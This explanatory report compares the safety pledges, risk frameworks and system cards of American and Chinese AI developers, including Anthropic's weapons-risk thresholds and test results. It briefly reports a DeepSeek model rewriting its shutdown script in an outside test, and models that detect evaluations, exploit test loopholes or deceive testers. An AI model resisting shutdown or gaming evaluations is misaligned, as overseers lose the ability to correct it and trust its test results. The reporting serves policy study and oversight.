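# What American and Chinese AI developers publish about safety, and what each country can learn from it

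## The documents, their authors and the questions to ask of them

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about the dangers those models might pose and the steps the companies take against them. Some documents are policies for every model a company makes, some report the tests of a single model, and some are a page of promises signed by many parties. The leading American developers have issued such documents since late 2023. Most Chinese models have been released without published safety results. That began to change only in late 2026, when DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, commissioned an outside assessment and then, on 3 December, published its own risk policy.

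The American and Chinese governments have a practical reason to read papers from each other's developers. Neither can inspect the other country's laboratories, but an epidemic or computer worm that started with a foreign model would spread across borders. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can use an AI system to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Foreigners mostly have to infer both from what the company publishes.

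### The developers and how they release their models

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and had published safety frameworks by June 2025, according to the Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). In China, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models, are probably the best known abroad. Baidu and MiniMax also build large models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, is relevant because it wrote a risk framework with Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, and DeepSeek's policy refers to that framework.

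The leading American models are mostly closed. Customers use them through the developer's website or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model, but they never get a copy of the model itself. The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, which means that the developer publishes the weights, the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone may download them, run the model on their own computers and alter it. There have always been exceptions. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, and that Baidu kept its models closed before it began to release some of them. DeepSeek offers both a hosted service and downloadable weights.

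How a firm releases a model determines what it can still do afterwards. A developer with a closed model can add a filter the day after someone finds a problem, or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Guardrails are the filters and monitors that a developer runs around a model on its own servers. They stay on those servers, as 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. An American paper's description of excellent guardrails may therefore give good grounds for confidence in a closed model but would count for little with an open-weight one.

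### Five kinds of evidence

A pledge is a short text in which many companies promise safety practices in general terms. The best-known example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments"), announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. That December, seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. Signing is easy, so a pledge is interesting largely for what its signatories do next. The Frontier Model Forum reports that more than a dozen companies published frameworks after Seoul.

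A safety framework is one developer's policy on how it will assess severe risks and what it will do at given levels of risk. Its central rule is that if a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability fixed in advance, the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. The developer then judges whether the model with its new safeguards is safe enough to release or to train further. Some frameworks also set red lines, levels of risk that the developer says it must not cross. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with no person guiding each step. The framework then required OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards.

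A system card accompanies the release of a particular model and describes its safety tests, their results and the safeguards applied. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed to continue publishing its findings with each frontier release, as it had for GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months. Each overlaps with the company's system cards but covers all its public models and some internal ones, and argues for an overall level of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, uses numbered claims to make its case about how the models behave, for instance that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways the case could fail, including that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

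In an outside evaluation, a body other than the developer designs and runs the test. Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model in November 2026 and found that it tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. The model did so 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). In the same month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that would examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models from the inside. These assessors can see things that people who download a model cannot, but they need the developer's consent.

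Open weights differ from the other evidence because they are the model itself, not a description of it. When Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December 2026, any laboratory in Washington could test the model without asking Alibaba. DeepSeek likewise argues that its own openness lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves. Openness does not let them see which tests the company ran before release, or who approved the release. Comparing test results also requires care, because Concordia AI's two figures show that results for the bare weights and the hosted service can differ by a factor of three for the same model.

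### The risks in question

Severe risks are harms on a very large scale from the most capable models, though there is no standard threshold for that scale. The Frontier Model Forum describes them as severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. It cites Britain's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. The forum also considers whether a model adds to the danger, so it does not count information that any search engine would find.

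Four dangers make up most of the subject:

- cyberattacks, where a model finds weaknesses in important systems and helps to exploit them;
- biological and chemical weapons, where a model supplies expertise that few people have;
- mass manipulation, where a model persuades or deceives people on a scale that changes what a population believes or does;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer a model, modify it or shut it down.

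DeepSeek's policy covers exactly these four. The forum's survey of American frameworks found a consensus forming on weapons (adding radiological and nuclear ones), cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour, but did not list manipulation. The forum, an American industry body, asserts that jurisdictions generally acknowledge the risks its members address. It is not the best source for this claim, but DeepSeek's list supports it on three of the four risks.

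The vocabulary is less settled than the list. Anthropic writes of "catastrophic" risks. DeepSeek writes of 系统性风险, "systemic risks", which the company says means the same as "frontier risks" (钛媒体, *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策*, 2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also uses "systemic", to cover both the catastrophic risks of a Californian statute and the systemic risks of the European Union's AI Act. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for effects on jobs and on human autonomy, and puts cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control under other headings. An American official who looked up DeepSeek's term there would find a chapter on the labour market rather than the risks DeepSeek means.

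### How the frameworks began

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, published a primer on the idea that month, and OpenAI credits METR with introducing it. OpenAI published its own first framework, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December, according to AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. The practice then spread through the Seoul commitments. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or revised a framework in 2025. They add that most such measures were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun writing some into law.

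Firms revise these texts often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth version in less than three years. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. A quotation without a version and a date is therefore nearly useless, and a foreign analyst working from a translation should find out which version the translator used.

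Rival firms also read these documents, and some frameworks depend on this because a company's commitments can rest partly on what it learns about other developers. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but concedes that it will often lack the information to know. DeepSeek sorts its models into tiers by comparing them with the strongest models of other developers.

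### Five questions

The same questions serve for a pledge, a framework or a system card, in either language.

1. Whom does the document bind? It may be one firm or many signatories, and it may cover every model or only those that the firm releases. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary; DeepSeek describes its own as an internal framework.
2. What triggers action? The trigger can be a test result, a comparison with another model, or simply the judgement of an executive.
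3. What action follows? The range runs from a further round of analysis to a halt in training.
4. What evidence does the developer show? A reader wants to know what the tests were and how the model did, and whether the developer has held anything back.
5. Who outside the firm checks it? Here the points to establish are who chose the checker, what the checker could see and whether the checker may publish.

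A sentence in the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a fair test of these questions. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks.

The sentence binds only OpenAI, and only when it deploys a model that has reached the "High" threshold, which OpenAI itself judges. OpenAI could keep a dangerous model in its laboratory for a year without breaking this rule, which is presumably why the next sentence extends the duty to development once a model reaches the higher, "Critical" level. How long deployment must be delayed depends on the word "sufficiently", which the sentence does not define with a number or a test. The framework leaves that decision to people. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation,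 and a committee of the board oversees the result.

The sentence contains nothing about evidence, so a reader has to go to the findings that OpenAI publishes with each release. It doesn't provide for an outside check either. The advisory group and the board committee both belong to OpenAI, and the four embedded assessors arrived in November 2026 under separate arrangements. The sentence is a real commitment with a definite trigger, but it leaves the hardest judgement, how much risk is too much, to the company that wants to sell the model. This isn't a sign of bad faith, because risk estimates in this field are still mostly qualitative, as the Frontier Model Forum admits, and a firm that gave a precise figure might only be pretending to know it.

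### What a firm says and what it does

A document is direct evidence of what a firm says but only indirect evidence of what it does, which may be more or less than it says.

OpenAI's 2023 framework set up a dedicated preparedness team. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI said that the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The text of the framework can't settle who was right. Having a framework in force doesn't rule out accidents either. That same month, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI acknowledged a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. 刘 raises a similar doubt about whether the commitments that DeepSeek and its competitors write for themselves would hold when safety conflicts with commercial interest.

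A company may also do more than it publishes. Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, repeated a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly completed a frontier risk evaluation. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither the scope nor the timing of the work is known.

Even a candid report of test results can be falsely reassuring, because the tests have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

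Anthropic's promise to publish a risk report every three to six months is relatively easy to check, because anyone abroad can see whether a report came out on time. Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its own main procedures. Under the policy, the reviewers do not judge whether the models turned out to be safe.

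## Reading the pledges: Seoul and the Chinese industry commitments

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The deadline makes this promise unusually easy to check. The Chinese industry commitments of December 2024 contain no such promise, although the two pledges are very similar in places and people often describe them as nearly identical.

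### What the Seoul signatories promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the pledge as of September 2024. The pledge has a preamble and eight numbered commitments, of which II and IV are the most important.

Under commitment II, signatories set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They must explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations and monitor how close a model is to a breach. A company may define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk or by the safeguards in place. It should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold, so a general assurance that the company keeps risks acceptable would not be enough.

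Under Commitment IV, signatories continue to develop or deploy a model only if they judge that the remaining risk is below the threshold. In the extreme case, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". As in OpenAI's framework, though, the company judges whether a model has reached the threshold. It also sets the threshold, and could set it so high that it would never have to stop.

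Commitment IV applies regardless of what competitors do. In July 2026, however, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from an American non-profit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing competitors. The Seoul text lets a signatory change its approach if it explains the change publicly. It is doubtful that this covers dropping a pledge to pause unilaterally, and a Chinese analyst would be right to ask whether it does.

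In Commitment VII, companies promise to tell the public how they carry out the pledge, except where publication would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, including the government of the country where they are headquartered, so a Chinese signatory's confidential material would go to Beijing and an American one's to Washington. On a plain reading, the exception allows a company to leave details out of its safety framework but not to withhold the whole framework, because companies promise separately in the preamble to publish one.

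The pledge applies only to "frontier" models, which it defines as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company some way behind the leaders could also avoid the pledge by arguing that none of its models qualifies.

A reader who relied on a Chinese summary could miss most of this. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, gives the Seoul pledge one sentence in its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. According to the report, the signatories promised to complete designated tests before release. The pledge designates no tests, and the summary omits the thresholds and the commitment to halt.

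### Which Chinese companies signed, and whether they published

Zhipu, a Beijing developer that now trades as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. The organisers had approached other Chinese firms before the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

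Many copies of the list, including AGORA's, show only those 16. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the British government added Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, as the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported. That makes 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists no later additions. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed.

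None of the three Chinese signatories appears to have published the promised framework, although sources conflict on Zhipu. In a November 2025 table, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress. In its July 2026 index, which uses evidence up to 3 June, the institute states that the company has "no published framework".

The earlier entry most likely came from Zhipu itself. In a July 2025 questionnaire, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies to choose the status of their framework from a list that included "Published & Implementation in progress". The table has almost exactly those words beside Zhipu's name. In October, a month before the table appeared, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), three researchers on Chinese AI policy, wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the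 Seoul commitments. If a company has published a framework, somebody should be able to produce the document, which would be better evidence than a tick in a table.

The latest evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI is the October 2025 verdict, which is older than the evidence on the other companies because the institute's index does not grade these two. Both signed three days before the deadline, which left them no realistic chance of meeting it, but that does not explain why they still had not complied in the months that followed.

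Frameworks are missing outside China too. Elmgren and colleagues call compliance patchy worldwide, and the 2026 index still recommends that Mistral, a French company among the first 16 signatories, publish a full framework. The large American signatories have published theirs.

### The Chinese industry commitments, clause by clause

Seventeen companies endorsed the Chinese pledge on 24 December 2024, including all three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, along with DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The AI Industry Alliance, which organised the pledge, works closely with CAICT.

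AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists the companies under literal English translations of their registered names, so a search for "DeepSeek" finds nothing. DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest", MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu" and 01.AI as "Beijing Zero One Everything". ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is listed through its subsidiary Volcano Engine.

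Five more companies had joined by July 2025: Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE. They are better known for phones, network equipment and computer security than for large models. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026. Some sources still give the older figure of 17, including a China Daily article about this year's *International AI Safety Report*. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, is on neither the Chinese list nor the Seoul one.

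The pledge has six clauses. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), clauses 1 to 5 kept their wording when CAICT presented a new version in July 2025, so the Chinese text printed then applies to both versions. Clause 6 changed, and the table below gives the December wording. Red-teaming, which both pledges include, means attacking a model on purpose to find out how it fails.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | Found in |
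|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Set levels of intolerable risk, explain them, give examples (II) | Set "risk baselines" that fit actual needs (1) | Thresholds in Seoul only |
| Halt | Do not develop or deploy if risk cannot be kept below the threshold (IV) | No clause | Seoul only |
| Safety framework | Publish one by the Paris summit (preamble) | No clause | Seoul only |
| Risk management | Assess risks across the model's life cycle (I) | Manage risks across the life cycle (1) | Both |
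| Responsibility in the firm | Assign roles and resources (VI) | Name a leader, set up a specialist team (1) | Both |
| Testing | Red-team for severe and novel threats, with internal and external testers (preamble) | Red-team before each release or update; test large models for use in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law (2) | Both, with different targets |
| Outside evaluators | Consider their results as appropriate (I); explain the part outsiders play (VIII) | No clause | Seoul only |
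| Open-source releases | No clause | Take appropriate safety measures (1) | China only |
| Training and user data | No clause | Detect tampering with training data, encrypt business data, restrict access (3) | China only |
| Security of systems | Protect unreleased weights from intruders and insiders (preamble) | Monitor software and hardware, run simulated attacks, plan for incidents (4) | Both, with different targets |
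| Public information | Report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses (preamble) | Disclose functions, suitable fields, limitations and possible risks (5) | Both |
| Withholding | Allowed for risk or commercial secrecy; share details with the home government (VII) | No clause | Seoul only |
| Research | Give priority to societal risks (preamble) | Study risks from agents and robots, share findings (6) | Both |

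The closest thing to a threshold in the Chinese pledge is the "safety risk baseline" (安全风险基线) in clause 1. Companies are to set baselines "in keeping with actual needs" (符合实际需求), which the English version shortens to "realistic". The clause does not specify whose needs these are or what happens when a model falls short. A company could honour it by setting a strict baseline and treating it as a threshold, or by setting a modest one and telling nobody.

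The Chinese text covers issues with open-source releases that the Seoul text leaves out. This matters a good deal for companies that release their model weights, although the promise of "appropriate measures" is very vague. The Chinese clauses on data are also more specific than anything in the Seoul text. They address real problems, such as corrupted training data and leaks of users' files, but few of these would be severe risks.

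### One word for safety and security

The Chinese title of the pledge is 人工智能安全承诺. The word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security. The Chinese terms for food safety (食品安全), cybersecurity (网络安全) and national security (国家安全) all use it. English speakers tend to use "safety" for accidents and unintended harm and "security" for protection against an enemy. Chinese writers can make that distinction when they need to, but they have to add words to 安全 to do so.

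The ambiguity has some consequences in government. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), China's leaders held a study session on national security in February 2025 that placed AI *anquan* under public security, next to disaster prevention, food and drug safety and cybersecurity. In Chinese, AI is one more item in a list of *anquan* problems, but an English reader sees AI safety classed as a policing or defence matter.

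安全 can mean "safety" or "security", and translators render it differently. New America's *Translation* (2019) of an earlier pledge, drafted by the same industry alliance that year, renders 安全可控 as "secure/safe and controllable". The English version of an official Chinese governance framework from 2024, which AGORA holds as *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, uses "safety" in its title and "security" in its first principle.

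Clause 1 of the industry commitments begins 设置安全团队. The Chinese wording did not change between December 2024 and July 2025, but the English translation went from "safety teams" to "security and safety teams". Someone comparing only the English versions might conclude that the companies had taken on a new duty, perhaps at the government's request.

Because 安全 means both "safety" and "security", a Chinese translation can hide a change from one to the other. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which CAICT's report interprets as a shift from large-scale risks to practical applications. The usual Chinese name, 人工智能安全研究所, fits both English names, so CAICT leaves the new one in English.

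Other differences have nothing to do with *anquan*. They come to light only when the two languages stand side by side, as they do in CAICT's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), the July text:

- In clause 2 the English has companies "rigorously test" their models. The Chinese has red-teaming by a professional team, and no adverb.
- In clause 5 the Chinese is the stronger version. Companies are to 公开披露, "publicly disclose", a model's functions and limitations, whereas in English they "provide clear information".
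- In the preamble, self-discipline is the key to 社会信任, the trust of society. The English has "the trust of the international community", so foreigners read a message about themselves that Chinese readers do not get.

None of this looks like deception, and the differences go in both directions. Still, an American who wants to hold a Chinese company to clause 5 should quote the Chinese text. The noun beside *anquan* is usually the best guide to whether it means safety or security. When the noun is data or infrastructure, it means security. In a clause on testing models, it may mean either, and the reader has to find out what the test was for.

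### What the signatories disclosed in July 2025

CAICT followed up on the pledge, asking the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 how they were carrying it out, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. According to Concordia AI, CAICT also encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods and referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as examples.

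The results came out in July 2025 on a website run by CAICT and the alliance. CAICT reports that 18 companies took part and that the site presents 43 typical practices under the six clauses. The practices cover the structure of safety teams, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response.

That is more than many voluntary pledges produce in seven months, but the entries contain little detail. Concordia AI, which is generally sympathetic to Chinese safety efforts, describes them as brief, "relatively generic" summaries of common practices that give little insight into individual companies. An official in Washington could learn from them that Chinese firms have safety teams and do red-teaming, but not how a given DeepSeek model performed or what baseline DeepSeek had set for it.

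No one outside the companies seems to have checked the entries either. CAICT writes in its January 2026 report that industry could "in future" (未来) use sandboxes and third parties to test what companies do, to help ensure that their disclosures are true. CAICT evidently thinks this testing still needs to be done.

### The July 2025 text: a second round or a work plan?

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT presented a new version of the pledge, officially titled in English *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*. Although it is called a framework, it is still a pledge. It keeps the first five clauses of the December version, rewrites the sixth and adds a seventh on international cooperation.

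The new clause 6 no longer mentions agents and robots. Instead, it commits signatories to assessing how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and to preventing misuse in "high-risk scenarios", though it names neither the fields nor the scenarios. This brings the text somewhat closer to addressing severe risks. On the day of its release, Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned more explicitly of misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

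Sources disagree about who has agreed to this version. Elmgren and colleagues treat it as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent". Others call that misleading. They say the text is the alliance's plan for later work, which no company had signed because it was never open for signature. They add that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original pledge. Concordia AI instead calls the text an updated version of the December commitments and mentions the five new signatories as part of the update.

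The document supports parts of each account. CAICT's copy has no company signatures, so no company stands out as missing. It presents the text in the name of the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network whose founding members are universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks. CAICT's 2026 report likewise attaches the 22 signatures to the December pledge and none to the July text.

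But "work plan" is not a good description either, because the text has no tasks, dates or division of labour. It is worded throughout as a set of promises: "we" will take these commitments as our code of conduct. CAICT added that it would work with "the signatory companies" to put the new text into practice, which suggests that it expected the December signatories to follow it too.

So DeepSeek's absence in July 2025 is not evidence that it backed away from anything. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to credit DeepSeek or any other company with the promises in the new clauses 6 and 7.

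### Two readings of the Chinese pledge

In a January 2025 article, Singer reads the December pledge as a sign of convergence and describes "a surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries on the need for safeguards. He points to shared promises on red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation, and to wording so similar that the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Chinese text. He also sees a pattern in the timing, since China launched its own global governance initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration in 2023. In his view, issuing a domestic version first lets China present a foreign idea as homegrown before it joins an international agreement.

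Singer argues that state backing gives the pledge more weight. The industry ministry guides the alliance, and the alliance's earlier recommendations, from 2019 and 2020, contributed to Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A pledge like this may therefore preview regulation in a way that an American one does not.

Much of this is accurate. The table's parallels are real, and some phrases nearly match, but the parallels are mostly in Seoul's preamble and its clauses on life-cycle risk management and internal roles. The Chinese pledge does not resemble Seoul's commitments II and IV. Singer concedes that Seoul is fundamentally about red lines and the Chinese pledge is not, and suggests that Beijing did not want to seem to overregulate an industry it was counting on for growth. He overstates the similarity once, when he says both groups of companies red-team for "severe threats".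 Only Seoul has equivalent wording, while the Chinese clause calls for attention to hospitals, schools and banks.

Singer hoped that in Paris more Chinese firms would join the Seoul commitments and publish frameworks. Two joined, but by October he and his co-authors had reported that none of the Chinese signatories had published one.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and official language, answered Singer in July 2025, calling the convergence imagined. He argues that a technical standard released by China's internet regulator in March 2025 better shows what Chinese companies mean by *anquan*. The standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, and covers 31 risks. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", which include threats to national unity. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the standard.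 A model needs the regulator's approval before it can legally launch in China.

Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models gave official-sounding statements and suggested no programmes. Alibaba's model suggested programmes, some of them government-sponsored.

This is good evidence that the same companies use red-teaming to enforce political censorship, and that an American should not assume "red-teaming" in a Chinese document refers to weapons. It is weaker evidence about the pledge, because none of the six clauses mentions socialist values or political content. A standard that companies must meet to sell a chatbot shows what the law requires of them, but a company that tests for forbidden opinions can also test for help with pathogens. The chatbot answers don't show whether anyone tested for help with pathogens.

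CAICT's 2026 report is a better test of the two readings, because CAICT drafted the pledge and explains in the report what companies should do. The report discusses models that resist shutdown or deceive their testers, which a reader of Colville's account would not expect. But it also uses 红线, "red lines", largely for legal compliance. Its example of a company with red lines is Alibaba, whose rules cover personal data, content, model safety and intellectual property. Its example for frontier risks, and how much of them a company should accept, is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. CAICT recommended the American idea but cited no Chinese company that had put it into practice.

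## Reading an American safety framework and system card

A reader has to compare an American developer's safety framework with a model's system card to learn whether the developer considers the model dangerous. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are a convenient example because the company applied them to three new releases between September and November 2026.

### Two thresholds for weapons

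In version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic sets one threshold for known weapons and another for new ones. It calls these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophe, and to use it. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. With such a model, a well-resourced team could go from design to release without recruiting any of the few world-leading specialists.

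Footnotes make some of these words more exact, though "significantly help" has no footnote. The "small number" of specialists is in the hundreds. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the weapon must be able to do at least about as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic compares the team's prospects with what they would be in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so this year's model can't look harmless merely because last year's was nearly as good.

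The policy then sets out, in separate columns, what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold and what it recommends to the industry as a whole. At CB-1 the company will keep or improve its "ASL-3" protections. These include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, vetting for users exempted from the classifiers, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft of the weights. At CB-2 it will extend protections at least that strong to more kinds of use, and will tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon.

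The industry column is more demanding. At CB-2 it calls for defences that would probably stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing the weights or getting round the safeguards. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations unilaterally, and its own promises are in a different column.

### What the testers did

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives the fullest recent account of the tests. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different guardrails. Anyone may use Fable, while Mythos has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users. For many of the weapons tests, Anthropic used an earlier version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The scores from those tests therefore reflect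 the model's underlying ability rather than what a customer would get from Fable.

| Test | Benchmark | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, covering how to acquire a pathogen | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA fragments that evade screening by gene synthesis companies | All five criteria met for all ten pathogens | Met for one of ten |
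| Biology experts' rating of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | None; 4 means comparable to a world-leading expert | Median of 2 |

For the expert ratings, specialists in chemical and biological defence worked through a catastrophic scenario with the model and then scored its help. A 2 means the model saved an expert meaningful time, and no expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. Two of the three chemists placed the model near the level of a knowledgeable expert, but the third gave it a 0, meaning it provided no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search. With only three chemists and such different scores, the ratings provide little evidence about chemical weapons risk.

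Another exercise paired five biologists with people skilled in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The firm that ran the exercise concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

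This result is awkward for Anthropic, which concluded that the model could not replace scarce experts. It responds that the specialists still noticed technical details the model missed, and that defending a crop is only one scenario. In the weapons exercises, the model had few new ideas, and its figures for yield and dose turned out to be guesses. It also reassured users about practical obstacles until they challenged it, and users who did not know how to challenge it carried its errors forward.

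### From scores to a verdict

The reasoning on CB-1 is fairly easy to follow. Mythos 5.1 passed both virology tasks, scored more than twice the experts' average on the image questions and mostly failed the DNA test. Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the threshold and that it is hard to be fully confident either way. The company therefore treats the model as having CB-1 abilities and applies the matching protections.

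Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reaches the same conclusion. The company treats the model as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2. Treating it as CB-1 is a precaution, so a Chinese official should not report that Anthropic has proved its model can help an amateur build a weapon. The official should not conclude that the danger is hypothetical either, because Anthropic takes it seriously enough to accept guardrails that also block some legitimate biology.

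The reasoning on CB-2 is much harder to check. Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The verdict on Mythos 5.1 had in turn rested partly on a comparison with Mythos 5. Such comparisons are reasonable when each model differs little from the one before, but small differences can add up to a large one over several models.

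Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next release on 9 November, and the company again judged that the model had not reached CB-2. The commentator Mowshowitz quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce what teams had done with it in a 16-hour exercise. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best came from a team of experts in the viruses concerned, which suggests that expertise still mattered.

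Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have changed it. That objection seems right, because readers can see that time saved went up and feasibility stayed low, but not how Anthropic weighs the two. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happens.

Scores from different cards can be hard to compare because the tests change. Anthropic updated the image test to work with newer models, and the update reversed the order of two of them. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but on the new one Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter. It also plans to drop the DNA test, because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory. If a test disappears from a card, the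 previous card may explain why, so its absence doesn't necessarily mean the developer is hiding something.

### What the company leaves out

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each risk report. Anthropic redacts the public version and may remove material for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or because publication would help an attacker. Since July it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. The redactions extend to the contents list of the August report, which includes a section called "Models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2". "Model 2" is presumably a model that Anthropic had not released.

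Anthropic must show an outside reviewer a nearly complete version of the report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the redactions are so heavy that outsiders could not judge the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it has crossed Anthropic's separate threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic decides whether it has. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, may also ask for a review, and Anthropic may arrange one voluntarily.

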